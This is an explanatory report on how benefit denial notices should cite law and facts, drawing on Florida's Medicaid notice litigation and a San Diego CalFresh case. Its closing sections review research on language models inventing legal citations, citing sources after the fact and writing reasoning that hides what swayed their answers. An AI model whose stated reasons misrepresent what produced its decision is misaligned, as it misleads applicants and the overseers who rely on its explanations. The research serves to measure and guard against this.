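The notices did cite law. Beneath the reason was a line for the law that supported the action, which the software filled from a table according to the reason code. Much of the table was wrong:

- For "income too high", it supplied a rule on the amount and duration of cash assistance, a different program.
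- For "same type of assistance", it could supply a statute on who qualifies for cash assistance.
- Another common citation did concern Medicaid, but it led to a rule that tells the department to check other categories before ending someone's coverage. It did not explain why her income was too high.
- Some cells were blank. Others held rows of X's, which the software printed on the notice in place of a law.

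In one case the cited law contradicted the decision. In March 2024 the department told Lily Mezquita, who had given birth the previous September, that her pregnancy Medicaid coverage had ended. The notice cited section 409.903 of the Florida Statutes, which gives new mothers coverage for twelve months after the pregnancy. A rule requiring a citation in every denial would not have caught this error if Florida had checked only that the citation field was filled in.

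### A family of eight counted as six

The court's findings about one plaintiff, a toddler it called A.V., show how much a notice could leave out. Her mother, Jennifer V., learned from the pediatrician's office in June 2023 that A.V. was losing Medicaid. She then found an eight-page notice in her online account. The first five pages covered changes in the Medically Needy program for various family members, and the decision to end A.V.'s Medicaid came after that. The stated reason was that someone in the household would "remain eligible for Medicaid under a different Medicaid coverage group", and the department cited the rule about checking other categories. That section of the notice did not mention income.

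The department denied the family benefits because it found that their monthly earnings were over the limit for a household of their size. Its figures for the earnings and the limit were both open to question.

The department counted six people in Jennifer V.'s household when it should have counted eight. A caseworker had failed to code one child as a tax dependent, and the department had left out another who received federal disability payments. The undercount lowered the income limit from $6,110 to $4,868. The notice listed seven people as losing coverage, so Jennifer V. could not have worked out that the department had used six by counting names.

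The department also recorded monthly earnings of $6,456.99, while the parents had reported $4,727.10. It had taken the father's pay from a database covering October to December 2022 and the mother's from one covering February and March 2023. The department did not ask the family for more recent pay records, although William Roberts, a policy specialist there, testified that it should have because the discrepancy was so large.

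The two disputed figures give four possible results:

| Monthly earnings | Limit for six people: $4,868 | Limit for eight people: $6,110 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As reported, $4,727.10 | Eligible, by $140.90 | Eligible, by $1,382.90 |
| As recorded, $6,456.99 | Ineligible, by $1,588.99 | Ineligible, by $346.99 |

The household size was the clearer mistake, but correcting it alone would not have saved A.V.'s coverage, because the recorded income was also above the higher limit for the corrected household size. Nobody knows whether that income figure was wrong for the spring of 2023, since the department never asked for the pay stubs that would have shown it.

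The notice included neither the household size nor the income. If it had, Jennifer V. could have seen that the state had left two members of her family out of the household and added more than $1,700 to the earnings on her application. Instead she assumed that A.V. was moving to KidCare, the state's children's insurance program. She phoned the department two or three times, waited on hold for at least 45 minutes, and never reached a person. While A.V. was uninsured, Jennifer V. paid for care with credit cards and skipped a check-up and a vaccination.

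In January 2024 the department rejected A.V. again, this time counting seven people. Roberts then reviewed the case himself, possibly because of the lawsuit. He counted eight, asked for recent pay stubs, and found her eligible. The state restored her coverage effective December 2023, six months after it had ended.

### Florida's defence

Florida argued that due process does not require a termination notice to recite individual facts or explain the law. The Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), a fact sheet from one of the two groups that represented the plaintiffs, gives the state's two reasons: people are presumed to know the law, and anyone who wants details can get them from the call centre or a local office. On this view, a notice is adequate if the recipient can learn from it what the state will do, when, and broadly why.

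Chianne D., the lead plaintiff, gave the best evidence for Florida's side. She had a toddler with cystic fibrosis and a newborn when the department sent her an eleven-page notice with eight sections on health coverage, several of them contradictory. But she testified that she had understood that Medicaid was ending for her and her daughter, when it would end, and that their income was the reason. She also knew she could ask for a hearing.

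The Supreme Court has supported parts of this argument. *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) arose after Congress cut the earnings deduction for food stamp households from 20 to 18 percent. Massachusetts told recipients about the change without giving each household its own figures. The Court upheld the notices, partly because it presumes that citizens know the law.

On appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the State of Florida's *States Initial Brief* (2026) argues that *Mullane*, not *Mathews*, sets the standard, that the judge misapplied *Goldberg*, and that she followed decisions from other circuits that had used the wrong test. Under *Mathews*, a court asks whether adding a line to the notice would prevent enough mistakes to justify its cost, and one can usually think of another useful line. Under *Mullane*, the court asks whether the notice was reasonably calculated to tell people what was happening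 and let them object. In *Dusenbery v. United States* (2002), the Supreme Court chose *Mullane* over *Mathews* to review how the FBI had notified a prisoner that it meant to keep his money, but that dispute concerned the notice's delivery rather than its contents.

Florida objects on procedural grounds too, saying the judge certified a class over the missing income information but also ruled on a separate complaint that the notices' layout obscured what the state was doing. The Florida Health Justice Project's *Answer Brief* (2026) replies that both complaints belong to a single due process claim.

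In the State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026), the state's lawyers also make a practical argument. They stress that the state has used the same mainframe to determine eligibility and generate notices for 35 years, though the current notice templates date from 2009. By the time of the trial, the department had begun a six-year, $183 million project to replace the mainframe, and it had scheduled the notices for the final year because they draw on data from the other parts. It estimated that restoring Medicaid for everyone in the group of 497,918 would cost $155 million a month, with the federal government paying more than half.

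### Why the judge rejected it

Chianne D. understood that the state was ending her Medicaid and the reason it gave, but she couldn't detect its mistake. She had recently given birth, so she was entitled to twelve months of coverage whatever her family earned. Because of a recurring fault, the department's mainframe closed that coverage after two months and evaluated her as an ordinary parent, subject to an income limit. The notice didn't mention this change. She asked for a hearing and then withdrew the request, still unaware that she qualified. The department learned of the error from her lawsuit and restored her coverage in September 2023.

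The same fault affected Mezquita and a third woman, Kimber Taylor. Printing their income and household size would not have revealed it, because both could have been accurate. The women needed to know which Medicaid category the state had tested them in. A new mother who saw that the state had treated her as an ordinary parent could at least have asked why.

Presuming that people know the law does not solve this problem. Jennifer V. could in principle have looked up the income limit for a family of eight, but not the household size or income that a caseworker had entered. *Atkins* concerned one change in the law that applied to everybody, whereas the class in Florida lost Medicaid over facts about particular households.

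Even the law was hard to find. The Florida Statutes set the income limit for children aged six to eighteen at 100 percent of the federal poverty level, while federal law and the state's actual practice put it at 133 percent. A state regulation still gave new mothers two months of coverage. The department published its income limits in a table without instructions, and Judge Howard wrote that she understood it only after hearing a good deal of testimony. Jarvis Ramil, a community health educator with a master's degree, needed a few months and help from colleagues and lawyers to learn to use the table and the policy manual. Roberts could not tell from A.V.'s notice, her family's online account or the department's website why the department had found her ineligible, and had to look at an internal screen.

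The remaining question was whether people could get the details by asking, as New York's welfare recipients could in *Goldberg*. In April 2024, callers to Florida's call centre asked to speak to an agent about 1.38 million times. On about 744,000 of those calls, the phone system told the caller to try again later and then disconnected. Many other callers gave up while on hold. Agents answered 444,319 calls, or 32 percent. The share of people who eventually got through was probably higher, because some called more than once. Mezquita called seven times on the day she received her first notice.

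Someone who reached an agent might still not learn why they had lost Medicaid, because only about 313 agents in the state were trained to explain it. Those agents couldn't see the deleted calculation either, and had to reconstruct it from the same income table.

The first agent Chianne D. called wrongly told her that her Medicaid had been extended. On her fourth call in two days, an agent told her what income the state had counted and which pay stubs it had used, so Florida was right that persistent callers could get some of the details. But none of the agents told her that she was entitled to coverage as a new mother. Mezquita had found that rule herself while she was still pregnant, but when she quoted the statute to an agent, the agent wrongly told her that her information was out of date.

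People who asked for a hearing received more documents, since the department had to send its evidence at least seven days beforehand, but the documents did not show how it had calculated their income. Some people never asked for one. Taylor, for example, decided not to appeal because her notice warned that if she lost, she would have to repay any benefits she received in the meantime, a warning that was false for Medicaid. In October 2023, after the plaintiffs had sued, the department changed "will" to "may" in the warning. It corrected the notice in April 2024, after the year of post-pandemic reviews had ended.

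Judge Howard did not consider the case a "close call". The National Health Law Program's *Stay Reponse Chianne D* (2026) quotes her conclusions about the "borderline incomprehensibility" of the notices and the inadequacy of the other sources of information. The evidence on those other sources was essential, because Florida would have had a much stronger argument that a brief notice was enough if most callers had quickly reached someone who could explain the decision correctly.

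### What an adequate notice would contain

Judge Howard barred Florida from ending Medicaid on financial grounds unless it gives "adequate notice", as WUSF's *Federal judge rules Florida violated due process of residents dropped from Medicaid* (2026) reported. The definition of the class points to two items that such a notice needs, the income that the state counted and the limit that it applied. Her findings suggest several more:

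- the number of people it counted in the household;
- the category of Medicaid in which it tested each person;
- whose coverage is ending, in a part of the letter that a reader can find;
- the actual reason, together with a law that supports it;
- an accurate account of the right to a hearing, including whether the person might have to repay anything.

For A.V., the first few of these would take up about two lines: we tested her as a child in a household of six, we counted $6,456.99 a month, and the limit is $4,868. To make the income useful, the state would also need to name the employers and the pay dates that it came from. Jennifer V. might have accepted a total that she didn't recognise, but she would have known that her husband's pay from the previous autumn was out of date. (A federal Medicaid regulation separately requires states to give specific reasons and the regulations that support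 them.)

The mainframe makes this harder, but not impossible. In October 2023 the department asked Deloitte, which maintains the system, to estimate the work of adding this information to its notices. Deloitte found that the change would affect several systems, because the mainframe deletes the income it has calculated and the limit it has applied. But a few weeks after the trial, Deloitte reprogrammed the mainframe to keep the code for "income too high", which it had also been deleting. That took about a month and a little over 500 hours, roughly a sixth of the hours the state's contract allows for improvements each quarter. The department's online accounts already showed people their own income limits for food and cash assistance.

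Another state, Oregon, had acted without waiting for new software. In November 2023 it announced that it would restore medical benefits to people it had found over the income or asset limits for one of its programs, and would pause further closures until it had improved its notices. It was concerned that people had not understood the notices.

Florida asked the Eleventh Circuit to suspend Judge Howard's order during the appeal, and the court refused. The Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026) explains that the state therefore had to keep pausing terminations until it corrected its notices, and that it had until May 1, 2026, to send corrected notices to people still without coverage, or else reinstate them.

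The court refused a stay but has not yet decided the appeal. It scheduled argument for August 12, 2026, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Medicaid notice battle heads to federal appeals court*. If the court accepts Florida's narrow reading of *Mullane*, the state might have to correct only the false reasons and the confusing layout. It could then send Jennifer V. a clear one-page letter stating that her daughter's Medicaid would end on May 31 because the family's income was too high, without telling her that the state had counted six people.

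## What a citation must point to

Such a letter would give Jennifer V. a reason for the decision but no way to check it. A useful citation lets her, or someone helping her, apply the same rule to the same facts and see whether they reach the same decision.

### Reasons, codes and explanations

On June 30, 2020, San Diego County told a man who lived alone that it would end his CalFresh benefits (California's version of SNAP) because his gross income was over the limit for a household of one. He asked for a hearing and lost. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reproduces the state's hearing decision, which shows how the county reached its figures.

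The county's letter gave the man a general reason for the decision. He could tell that income was the problem, but not what income the county had counted.

A reason code is a label that staff or software use to look up a reason or a rule. The hearing decision lists two such numbers, 261-2 and 265-2, after its summary. The California Department of Social Services publishes an index of similar numbers, in which 210-5, for example, stands for the record retention requirements in CalFresh. A reader without the index can't tell what a number means. If an agency's software uses a code to look up which law to print, as Florida's did in *Chianne D.*, a mistake in that code's entry appears in every letter that uses it.

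An explanation of how a program reached its output can be accurate and still not show that the law allows the decision. For example, three changes of address might raise a household's risk score in a statistical model, but they are not a ground for ending food assistance. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla argue that an agency's letter has to justify the decision in law whether a model, a rules engine or a caseworker produced it, and that making models easier to interpret doesn't provide that justification.

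A citation identifies the legal provision that the agency applied and, in the fuller sense, the facts it applied the provision to.

### Four grades of citation

The man in San Diego earned $12 an hour at Target, and the county expected him to work 14 hours a week. He also received $900 in unemployment pay every two weeks. The county converted both to monthly amounts:

- wages: $12 × 14 hours × 2 weeks = $336, and $336 × 2.167 = $728.11
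- unemployment pay: $900 × 2.167 = $1,950.30
- total: $2,678.41

Section 63-409.111 of California's Manual of Policies and Procedures makes a household ineligible if its gross income is above the standard for its size. The most generous standard open to him was $2,082.00, and he was $596.41 over it. His letter could have cited this decision in more or less detail:

| What the letter cites | What it would contain in his case | Mistakes he could newly spot |
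| --- | --- | --- |
| The program's statute | The law that creates CalFresh | The county has applied the law of another program. |
| The exact provision and the version in force | Section 63-409.111, with the limits for October 2019 to September 2020 | The test does not cover people like him, or the limit is last year's. |
| The provision and the facts | The same, plus a household of one, $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment pay, against a limit of $2,082.00 | The county has the wrong household size, or has counted income he doesn't have. |
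| The provision, the facts, their sources and the arithmetic | The same, plus the hourly wage, the expected hours, the multiplier, and the report of June 11, 2020, that showed his unemployment pay | A record is out of date, or the county has counted a payment twice or multiplied it wrongly. |

A reference to the statute alone would have done little for him. The 95-page chapter that TennCare cited to everyone was hardly better.

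Citing the exact provision is most useful to people who were denied under a provision that does not cover them. The same part of the manual, in the California Department of Social Services' *Food Stamp Regulations*, applies only a net income test to households with an elderly or disabled member. This also applies to someone who is 59 on the day of the application but turns 60 before the end of that month. An applicant in that position who looked up the cited section could discover that the county had used the wrong test.

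The letter needs to cite the version as well as the section number, because the limits change every October under the same number. The limits in the man's case came from a state notice of August 2019, which LSNC's *CalFresh cost-of-living adjustments* summarises. For the year that ended in September 2026, the limit for one person was $2,610, according to San Diego County's *Income Limits*. His 2020 income would have been only $68.41 over that limit.

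A citation to the right version of the right section can still leave unclear which test the agency used. The hearing decision attributes two limits to section 63-409.111, $2,082 and $1,354, but the county's calculation showed only the lower one. The claimant's actual income was over both. If he had lost his job at Target, his unemployment pay alone would have been $1,950.30, which is over the lower limit but under the higher one.

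Section numbers are also easy to get wrong. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla attribute the gross income rule to section 63-409.111 in their walkthrough of this case, but to section 63-301.1 in a sample of the rules they encoded.

The facts alone might have misled him. In an ordinary month, with two paydays from each source, he received $2,472, so he would not have recognised $2,678.41 as his income. The difference comes from the multiplier, which spreads 26 fortnightly payments over 12 months. If the letter had shown the arithmetic, he could have seen where the extra $206 came from.

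In other cases the error is in the arithmetic. According to LSNC's *Calculating CalFresh Overissuances*, a legal aid organisation's summary of state guidance from 2024, counties checking whether a household failed to report that its income had passed a threshold must use the income it actually received, and may not multiply weekly earnings by 4.3. Suppose a woman earns $320 a week and the threshold is $1,354, as it was for one person in 2020. In a month with four paydays she receives $1,280 and has nothing to report. Multiplying by 4.3 gives $1,376, and the county accuses her of failing to report income over the threshold. If its letter contained only the total, she could not tell where the extra $96 came from.

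The sources matter because some of the cited facts are forecasts. The county estimated the 14 hours a week from what the man had reported. California counts income that a household can reasonably expect to receive, and he testified in September that his unemployment pay might end that month. Someone who can see which forecast the county made can correct it when it stops being true.

His main objection at the hearing was that someone had said his unemployment pay would not count. More detail about the income limit would not have answered that, but section 63-502.142 does, because it lists unemployment compensation as unearned income. If the county's letter had cited that section too, he might have dropped the appeal. Instead he kept receiving benefits until the decision, knowing he might have to repay them. So a good citation can also save people from contesting correct decisions.

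Agencies can produce this much detail, at least for income. A repayment demand form from the California Department of Social Services (2011) has separate lines for cash aid, for Social Security and unemployment pay, and for other income, with a column for each month. According to CalFresh Guide's *Written notice required when the county plans to stop or change someone’s benefits*, the state's newer forms for approvals, denials and changes include a budget. Counties had from October 2024 to October 2025 to start using them, depending on their software.

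A denial letter that itemises each household member's wages discloses them to whoever opens it, which could endanger a woman who is hiding money from a violent partner. The agency can reduce that risk by printing only the totals and giving each adult their own details separately, but that takes more work than sending a single form letter.

### Why one citation may not be enough

The man's letter rested on one failed test. Strictly, that was not enough to show that he was ineligible, because CalFresh has several ways to qualify. In general:

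eligible = route 1 succeeds, or route 2 succeeds, … or route *n* succeeds

ineligible = route 1 fails, and route 2 fails, … and route *n* fails

Each route to eligibility is a list of conditions. An agency can approve an applicant who meets every condition on any one route, so to deny her it must find at least one failed condition on each route.

CalFresh Guide's *Income limits* lists the main ways a household can meet the program's income rules. A household in which everyone receives cash welfare qualifies whatever its income. A household with an elderly or disabled member skips the gross income test and has to meet only the net test, which counts income after deductions. Other households must have gross income at or below 130 percent of the federal poverty level. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 273.9 Income and deductions* (2011) makes the same distinctions nationwide. California also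 has modified categorical eligibility, which raises the 130 percent limit to 200 percent. Los Angeles County's welfare department, DPSS, explains that most households get the higher limit because the county gives them a brochure about other services, but that households with a disqualified member can't use that limit.

For the man in San Diego, a complete denial would have looked like this:

| Route | Condition he failed |
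| --- | --- |
| Everyone in the household receives cash welfare | His income was wages and unemployment pay. |
| The household has an elderly or disabled member | He was not disabled or over 60. |
| Gross income within 200 percent of the poverty level | $2,678.41 is more than $2,082. |
| Gross income within 130 percent of the poverty level | $2,678.41 is more than $1,354. |

The hearing decision did record that nobody in the household was disabled or over 60. The reason quoted from the county's letter covers only income. A man with an unrecorded disability could have received the same letter, agreed with every figure in it, and never learned that the gross income test didn't apply to him. (He might still have failed the net income test.)

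Medicaid has many more routes. Lexaris' *42 CFR Part 435* lists separate rules for pregnant women, newborns, children under 19, adults with low incomes and people who receive Supplemental Security Income. A rule in the eCFR required states to continue Medicaid for four months for families that lost AFDC, the old form of cash welfare, only because a parent earned more or worked longer hours, provided they met certain other conditions. A pay rise could therefore close one route and open another, and a program that stopped at the first failed income test would miss the second route. The Turner children in Tennessee lost coverage because of a defect in a rule of this type.

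Under the federal renewal rule, a state Medicaid agency "must consider all bases of eligibility" before it finds someone ineligible and ends their coverage. This wording comes from the August 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. How far the agency must look is less clear. A related provision, also on CustomsMobile, concerns people who might qualify on some basis other than the standard income test. It covers them if they ask for such a decision, if they file a different type of application, or if the agency identifies them as potentially eligible from their forms or other information it has.

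An agency may rule out a route to eligibility because it knows that a person fails a condition, or because it has no information suggesting that she meets it. The citation should state which reason applies. If the agency writes "You are not disabled," she has to dispute a finding, but if it writes "We have no record of a disability," she can respond by sending a record. The second wording is also more honest if the agency never asked her about disability.

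### What the law requires in the United States

Medicaid has the strictest of the federal notice rules discussed here. Under eCFR's *§ 431.210 Content of notice*, the agency must give "a clear statement of the specific reasons" for its intended action and cite the specific regulations that support it, or the change in the law that requires it. This rule dates from 1979, long before anyone proposed the safeguard for decision agents. It covers the exact provision and, presumably through "specific reasons", some of the facts. It does not mention the source of each fact or the arithmetic.

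SNAP requires less than Medicaid. A state that is about to reduce or end SNAP benefits must explain the reason "in easily understandable language", according to eCFR's *§ 273.13 Notice of adverse action*. The notice must also include a phone number and, if possible, a contact's name, but the rule doesn't require it to cite a legal provision. The Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which covers children whose families earn somewhat too much for Medicaid, also requires the state to give reasons but not to cite a regulation, under eCFR's *§ 457.1180 Program specific review process*. So if a child moves from Medicaid to CHIP, federal rules require the state to cite regulations when it ends her Medicaid, but not if it later ends her CHIP coverage.

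States can go further, and California has done so for particular errors. The CalFresh Guide says that if a county claims a household did not send required proof, the notice must list each missing item, even if there is only one. A demand for repayment must give enough detail for the household to tell whether the county used incorrect information. When a county ends food assistance because someone has not met the work requirement, state regulations require it to list the months it counted against that person. The notice must also explain that the person can offer evidence that she worked, was exempt or had a good reason in any of those months. These rules seem a better model than a general duty to give reasons, because they require the notice to identify the facts most likely to be wrong and tell the person how to correct them.

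### Stating grounds in Europe

Dutch, French and German law all require agencies to give reasons for a refusal, but they differ on how much the agency must put in the letter. Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, the agency must give sound reasons when it announces the decision and, "if possible", cite the legal provision. In France, when an agency refuses a benefit that people are entitled to if they meet the legal conditions, it must state in writing the legal and factual considerations behind the refusal. Germany's rules for social benefits require the agency to state the essential factual and legal grounds.

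Under an exception to the German rule, an agency may omit its reasons when it issues many decisions of the same kind, or issues them by automated means, and the circumstances of the case do not call for reasons. The recipient can then demand the reasons within a year. The exception presumably suits routine approvals better than refusals, but it lets an agency explain less because a decision was automated, which is the opposite of the proposed safeguard.

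Under French law, a person subject to a decision based on an algorithm can ask the agency for the data it processed and their sources, the parameters it applied to her case, and the operations it carried out. In the San Diego case, such a request would have covered the wage record, the unemployment report and the multiplication by 2.167. However, the person has to ask, and people who do not suspect a mistake have little reason to.

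European Union law also gives people rights that concern the software. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a regulator or court, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

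For a simple income test, this kind of explanation gives nearly the same information as a full citation. If San Diego County had told the man that he would have passed with $596.41 less a month, he could have worked out the limit from his income. The two differ for a model's risk score, where an explanation might show a Dutch parent that her nationality raised her score without identifying any legal ground for taking back her allowance.

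Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 86 probably doesn't cover conventional rules engines, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act as adopted made Article 86 apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this type to December 2, 2027, so people may not be able to make much use of the right before then. Until then, and for rules engines afterwards, people in the EU depend mostly on their own country's administrative law to obtain the grounds for a refusal.

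### Lost documents, wrong manuals and unreadable letters

Suppose the home care worker sends her pay stub on time, the agency loses it, and the denial letter cites the rule on missing proof. The agency has quoted the rule correctly, but its claim that she sent no proof is false. As with Indiana's denials, she can send the stub again if the letter lists it as missing.

The absence of a document is harder to cite. If an agency denies an applicant because it has no pay stub from her, it can cite its request for the stub, with the date and the address it used, and a record of where staff or software looked before the denial. That record might show that someone checked the online uploads but not the mail. It would not help if the stub had been scanned into another family's file, because a search under her name would correctly find nothing. In that case, she needs a receipt from when she sent it.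 Applicants in Indiana would have benefited from both the search record and the receipt.

A citation to a manual raises a different problem, since a manual can be wrong about the law. California's manual, the Department of Social Services' *Food Stamp Regulations*, contains regulations, statutes, court decisions and operational standards, according to its introduction. The limits in the San Diego case come from a part labelled "Handbook". A reader who sees only a section number may not know whether it refers to binding law or to the department's instructions to its staff.

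Florida had a real conflict of this sort, although with a regulation instead of a manual. The regulation still gave new mothers two months of Medicaid after the state's statute had given them twelve. A termination notice could have cited the regulation accurately, but the termination would still have been unlawful. The agency should therefore cite the statute as well as whatever instructions its staff or software followed. Most recipients will not compare the two, but a legal aid lawyer can do so in minutes if the notice cites both. The conflict is much harder to find if the notice cites only the lower authority.

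All of this makes letters longer. A letter with a paragraph on each of Tennessee's more than 40 Medicaid categories would be as hard to use as the eleven pages Florida sent Chianne D. It would meet the Medicaid rule on citing regulations but be too hard for people to understand.

Much of that length is avoidable, because one fact often rules out many categories. If a man is 45, he is the wrong age for every category for children and for people over 65. If he is also not a parent, has no disability on record and earns more than the limit for adults, four or five lines may be enough to explain why he doesn't qualify under most of the forty categories. The agency could put the full list at the back for whoever helps him.

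One reasonable test for which facts go on the first page is to include any fact that would reverse the decision if it turned out to be wrong. In San Diego, that would have put both the wages and the unemployment pay on the first page, since removing either one would have put the man under the $2,082 limit. But in A.V.'s case in Florida, the test would have put the income on the first page and left the household size, the clearest mistake in her file, at the back.

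## Whether the cited reason is the real one

A letter can state the correct household size, income and limit and still misstate why the agency refused the claim. Suppose a decision agent refuses the home care worker's SNAP application and writes the letter itself. The citation in that letter must meet four conditions. Each example in the table meets every condition before the one it fails.

| What has to be true | A denial that fails there |
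| --- | --- |
| The provision exists. | The letter cites a section number that appears nowhere in the SNAP regulations. |
| The provision says what the letter claims. | The letter cites § 273.13 for the income limit. That section exists, but it is about notices. |
| The provision supports the denial on these facts. | The letter cites the gross income limit correctly, but her income is below it. |
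| The provision is what produced the denial. | Her income is over the limit, but the agent refused her because she had moved three times, and found the income rule afterwards. |

Florida's Medicaid notices failed in the first three ways, although no language model was involved. They contained rows of X's, cited rules for cash assistance, and cited the statute that entitled Lily Mezquita to the coverage she was losing.

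Anyone with the regulations can check whether the cited provision exists and what it says, and with the case file they can also check whether it supports the denial. But the denial letter and the file can't show what produced the decision, because the letter would read the same if the real reason had been something else, such as income.

The real cause of a denial matters less when the stated ground is sound and the rule is arithmetic. If the home care worker earns too much under every route to SNAP, she isn't entitled to it, whatever led the agent to refuse her. The real cause matters more when the rule calls for judgment. If it was unclear whether she and a flatmate were one household, an agent could resolve the doubt against her because of her address history, then cite the household rule. The cause also matters more when an agency examines some people more closely than others, as the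 Dutch tax authority did when it used a risk score to choose whose claims its officials reviewed.

### Deciding first and citing afterwards

A language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece in light of what came before. If an agent writes "denied" and then the reason, the written reason cannot have influenced the decision. The model is completing a letter that already contains a refusal, and a likely continuation is a rule that fits a refusal. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) gives the two possible orders in symbols, where *y* is the answer, *ε* is the explanation and ⊕ means "followed by":

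- explanation after the fact: *y* ⊕ *ε*
- reasoning before the answer: *ε* ⊕ *y*

Putting the reasoning first lets it affect the answer but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models of the time on pairs of opposite questions. Sometimes a model answered "No" to both questions and changed its arguments to support each answer.

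Giving the model documents to cite doesn't guarantee that it relied on them either. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used the term "post-rationalization" for citing a document to fit an answer the model already had. For example, a model that had learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a document that says so without having relied on it. The citation would be correct, and it would look the same as a citation of a document the model had relied on.

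People can do this too. In Florida, the mainframe decided first and a caseworker then picked the reason from a list.

### How often the cited law is wrong

The best models now rarely invent legal provisions. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law, had them cite from memory, and compared every cited section with the statutes. The 13 proprietary models invented almost nothing. Some smaller models did much worse. Qwen3-8B, which an agency could run on its own machines, made up 19.2 percent of the sections it cited. Of the 19,815 invented citations, 16,209 named a law that was not in the statute book, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

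Software can catch citations to sections that don't exist by looking up each cited section in a list. The list has to be complete, because *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) found that the measured rate of false citations depends on how much of the law the checking database covers. A benefits agency can keep a complete list more easily than a court can, because it applies a limited body of rules.

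A real provision cited for something it doesn't say is harder to catch than an invented one, because looking it up in a list shows only that it exists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without internet access. Only about half of the provisions they cited in written answers were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. The best model got 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers.

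Models do even worse at recalling court cases. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), the strongest model scored below 7 out of 100 when asked to supply the right citations from memory.

A decision agent would normally be able to search the policy manual. This should help, but a search can miss the right rule, and then the agent needs to stop instead of citing the closest match. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this with passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose what that case had decided from five options, or answer that none was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case. The six text-generating models picked one of the five wrong options in 38 to 86 percent of those items. They were mostly inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, so a stronger one might do better.

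Demir also used a second model to check the answers of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six. The second model returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the system accepted an answer only if both models agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items. But it sent 12.7 percent of items to a person even though the right option was there, compared with 3.0 percent for Gemini alone. A benefits agency should probably accept that trade for denials, because an unnecessary review takes some of a worker's time, while a wrong refusal can leave a family without groceries.

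A language model that checks citations can produce many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was 55.0 percent. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Nava built a chatbot for people who help others apply for benefits, and it leaves the check to the reader. It shows a direct quotation from the source beside each answer so that the reader can notice when it has used the wrong source.

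### Correct rules that don't support the decision

A model given the right rules may still reach the right decision on inadequate grounds. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models written rules and case facts from four areas, including policy and administrative regulations, and compared the reasoning behind each correct decision with the grounds that the rules required. In one example, a model rightly rejected a claim but cited a missed deadline that a waiver had excused. The real ground was that the policy didn't cover the claim.

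On average, 40.2 percent of correct decisions had incomplete grounds, with a range of 24.8 to 76.7 percent across the models. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because a human review of 360 automatic labels found that the labelling had missed about a fifth of the complete explanations. The best of 17 other models used as evaluators ranked a complete explanation above an incomplete one only about 58 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

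A complete, correct ground can still mislead an applicant who has failed more than one test. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) collected explanations of denials from 20 models under rules for SNAP, public housing, student aid and computer access. One hypothetical family had assets over the $100,000 limit for public housing and owned a home it could live in, either of which made it ineligible. A model told the family only about the assets. If the family had reduced them below the limit and reapplied, it would have been denied again.

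In 37 percent of the explanations that stated at least one reason in full for a multi-reason denial, no change to the facts mentioned would have reversed the decision. Arunkumar also had models review the explanations. GPT-6 Luna rated 84 percent of them as correct or nearly so, but those ratings did little to separate the useful explanations from the useless ones. When asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, the model separated them almost perfectly. An agency that uses a model to review draft letters should therefore ask it that question.

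### Whether stated reasons match what drove the answer

Researchers find out what influenced a model by changing something in its input and checking whether the output changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) did this with citations in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a question and five passages, and had it cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words from the answer into a passage the model had not cited and ran the question again.

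In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the model never cited that passage for that claim. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers did no better. These rates may understate the problem, since the model could also have added a citation afterwards in cases where the citation did not move.

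Other experiments plant a hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added lines such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to exam questions. When a model changed its answer to D, they checked whether its written reasoning cited the hint as an influence. Models trained to reason at length did this much more reliably than other models. However, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a separate 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20 percent of the time.

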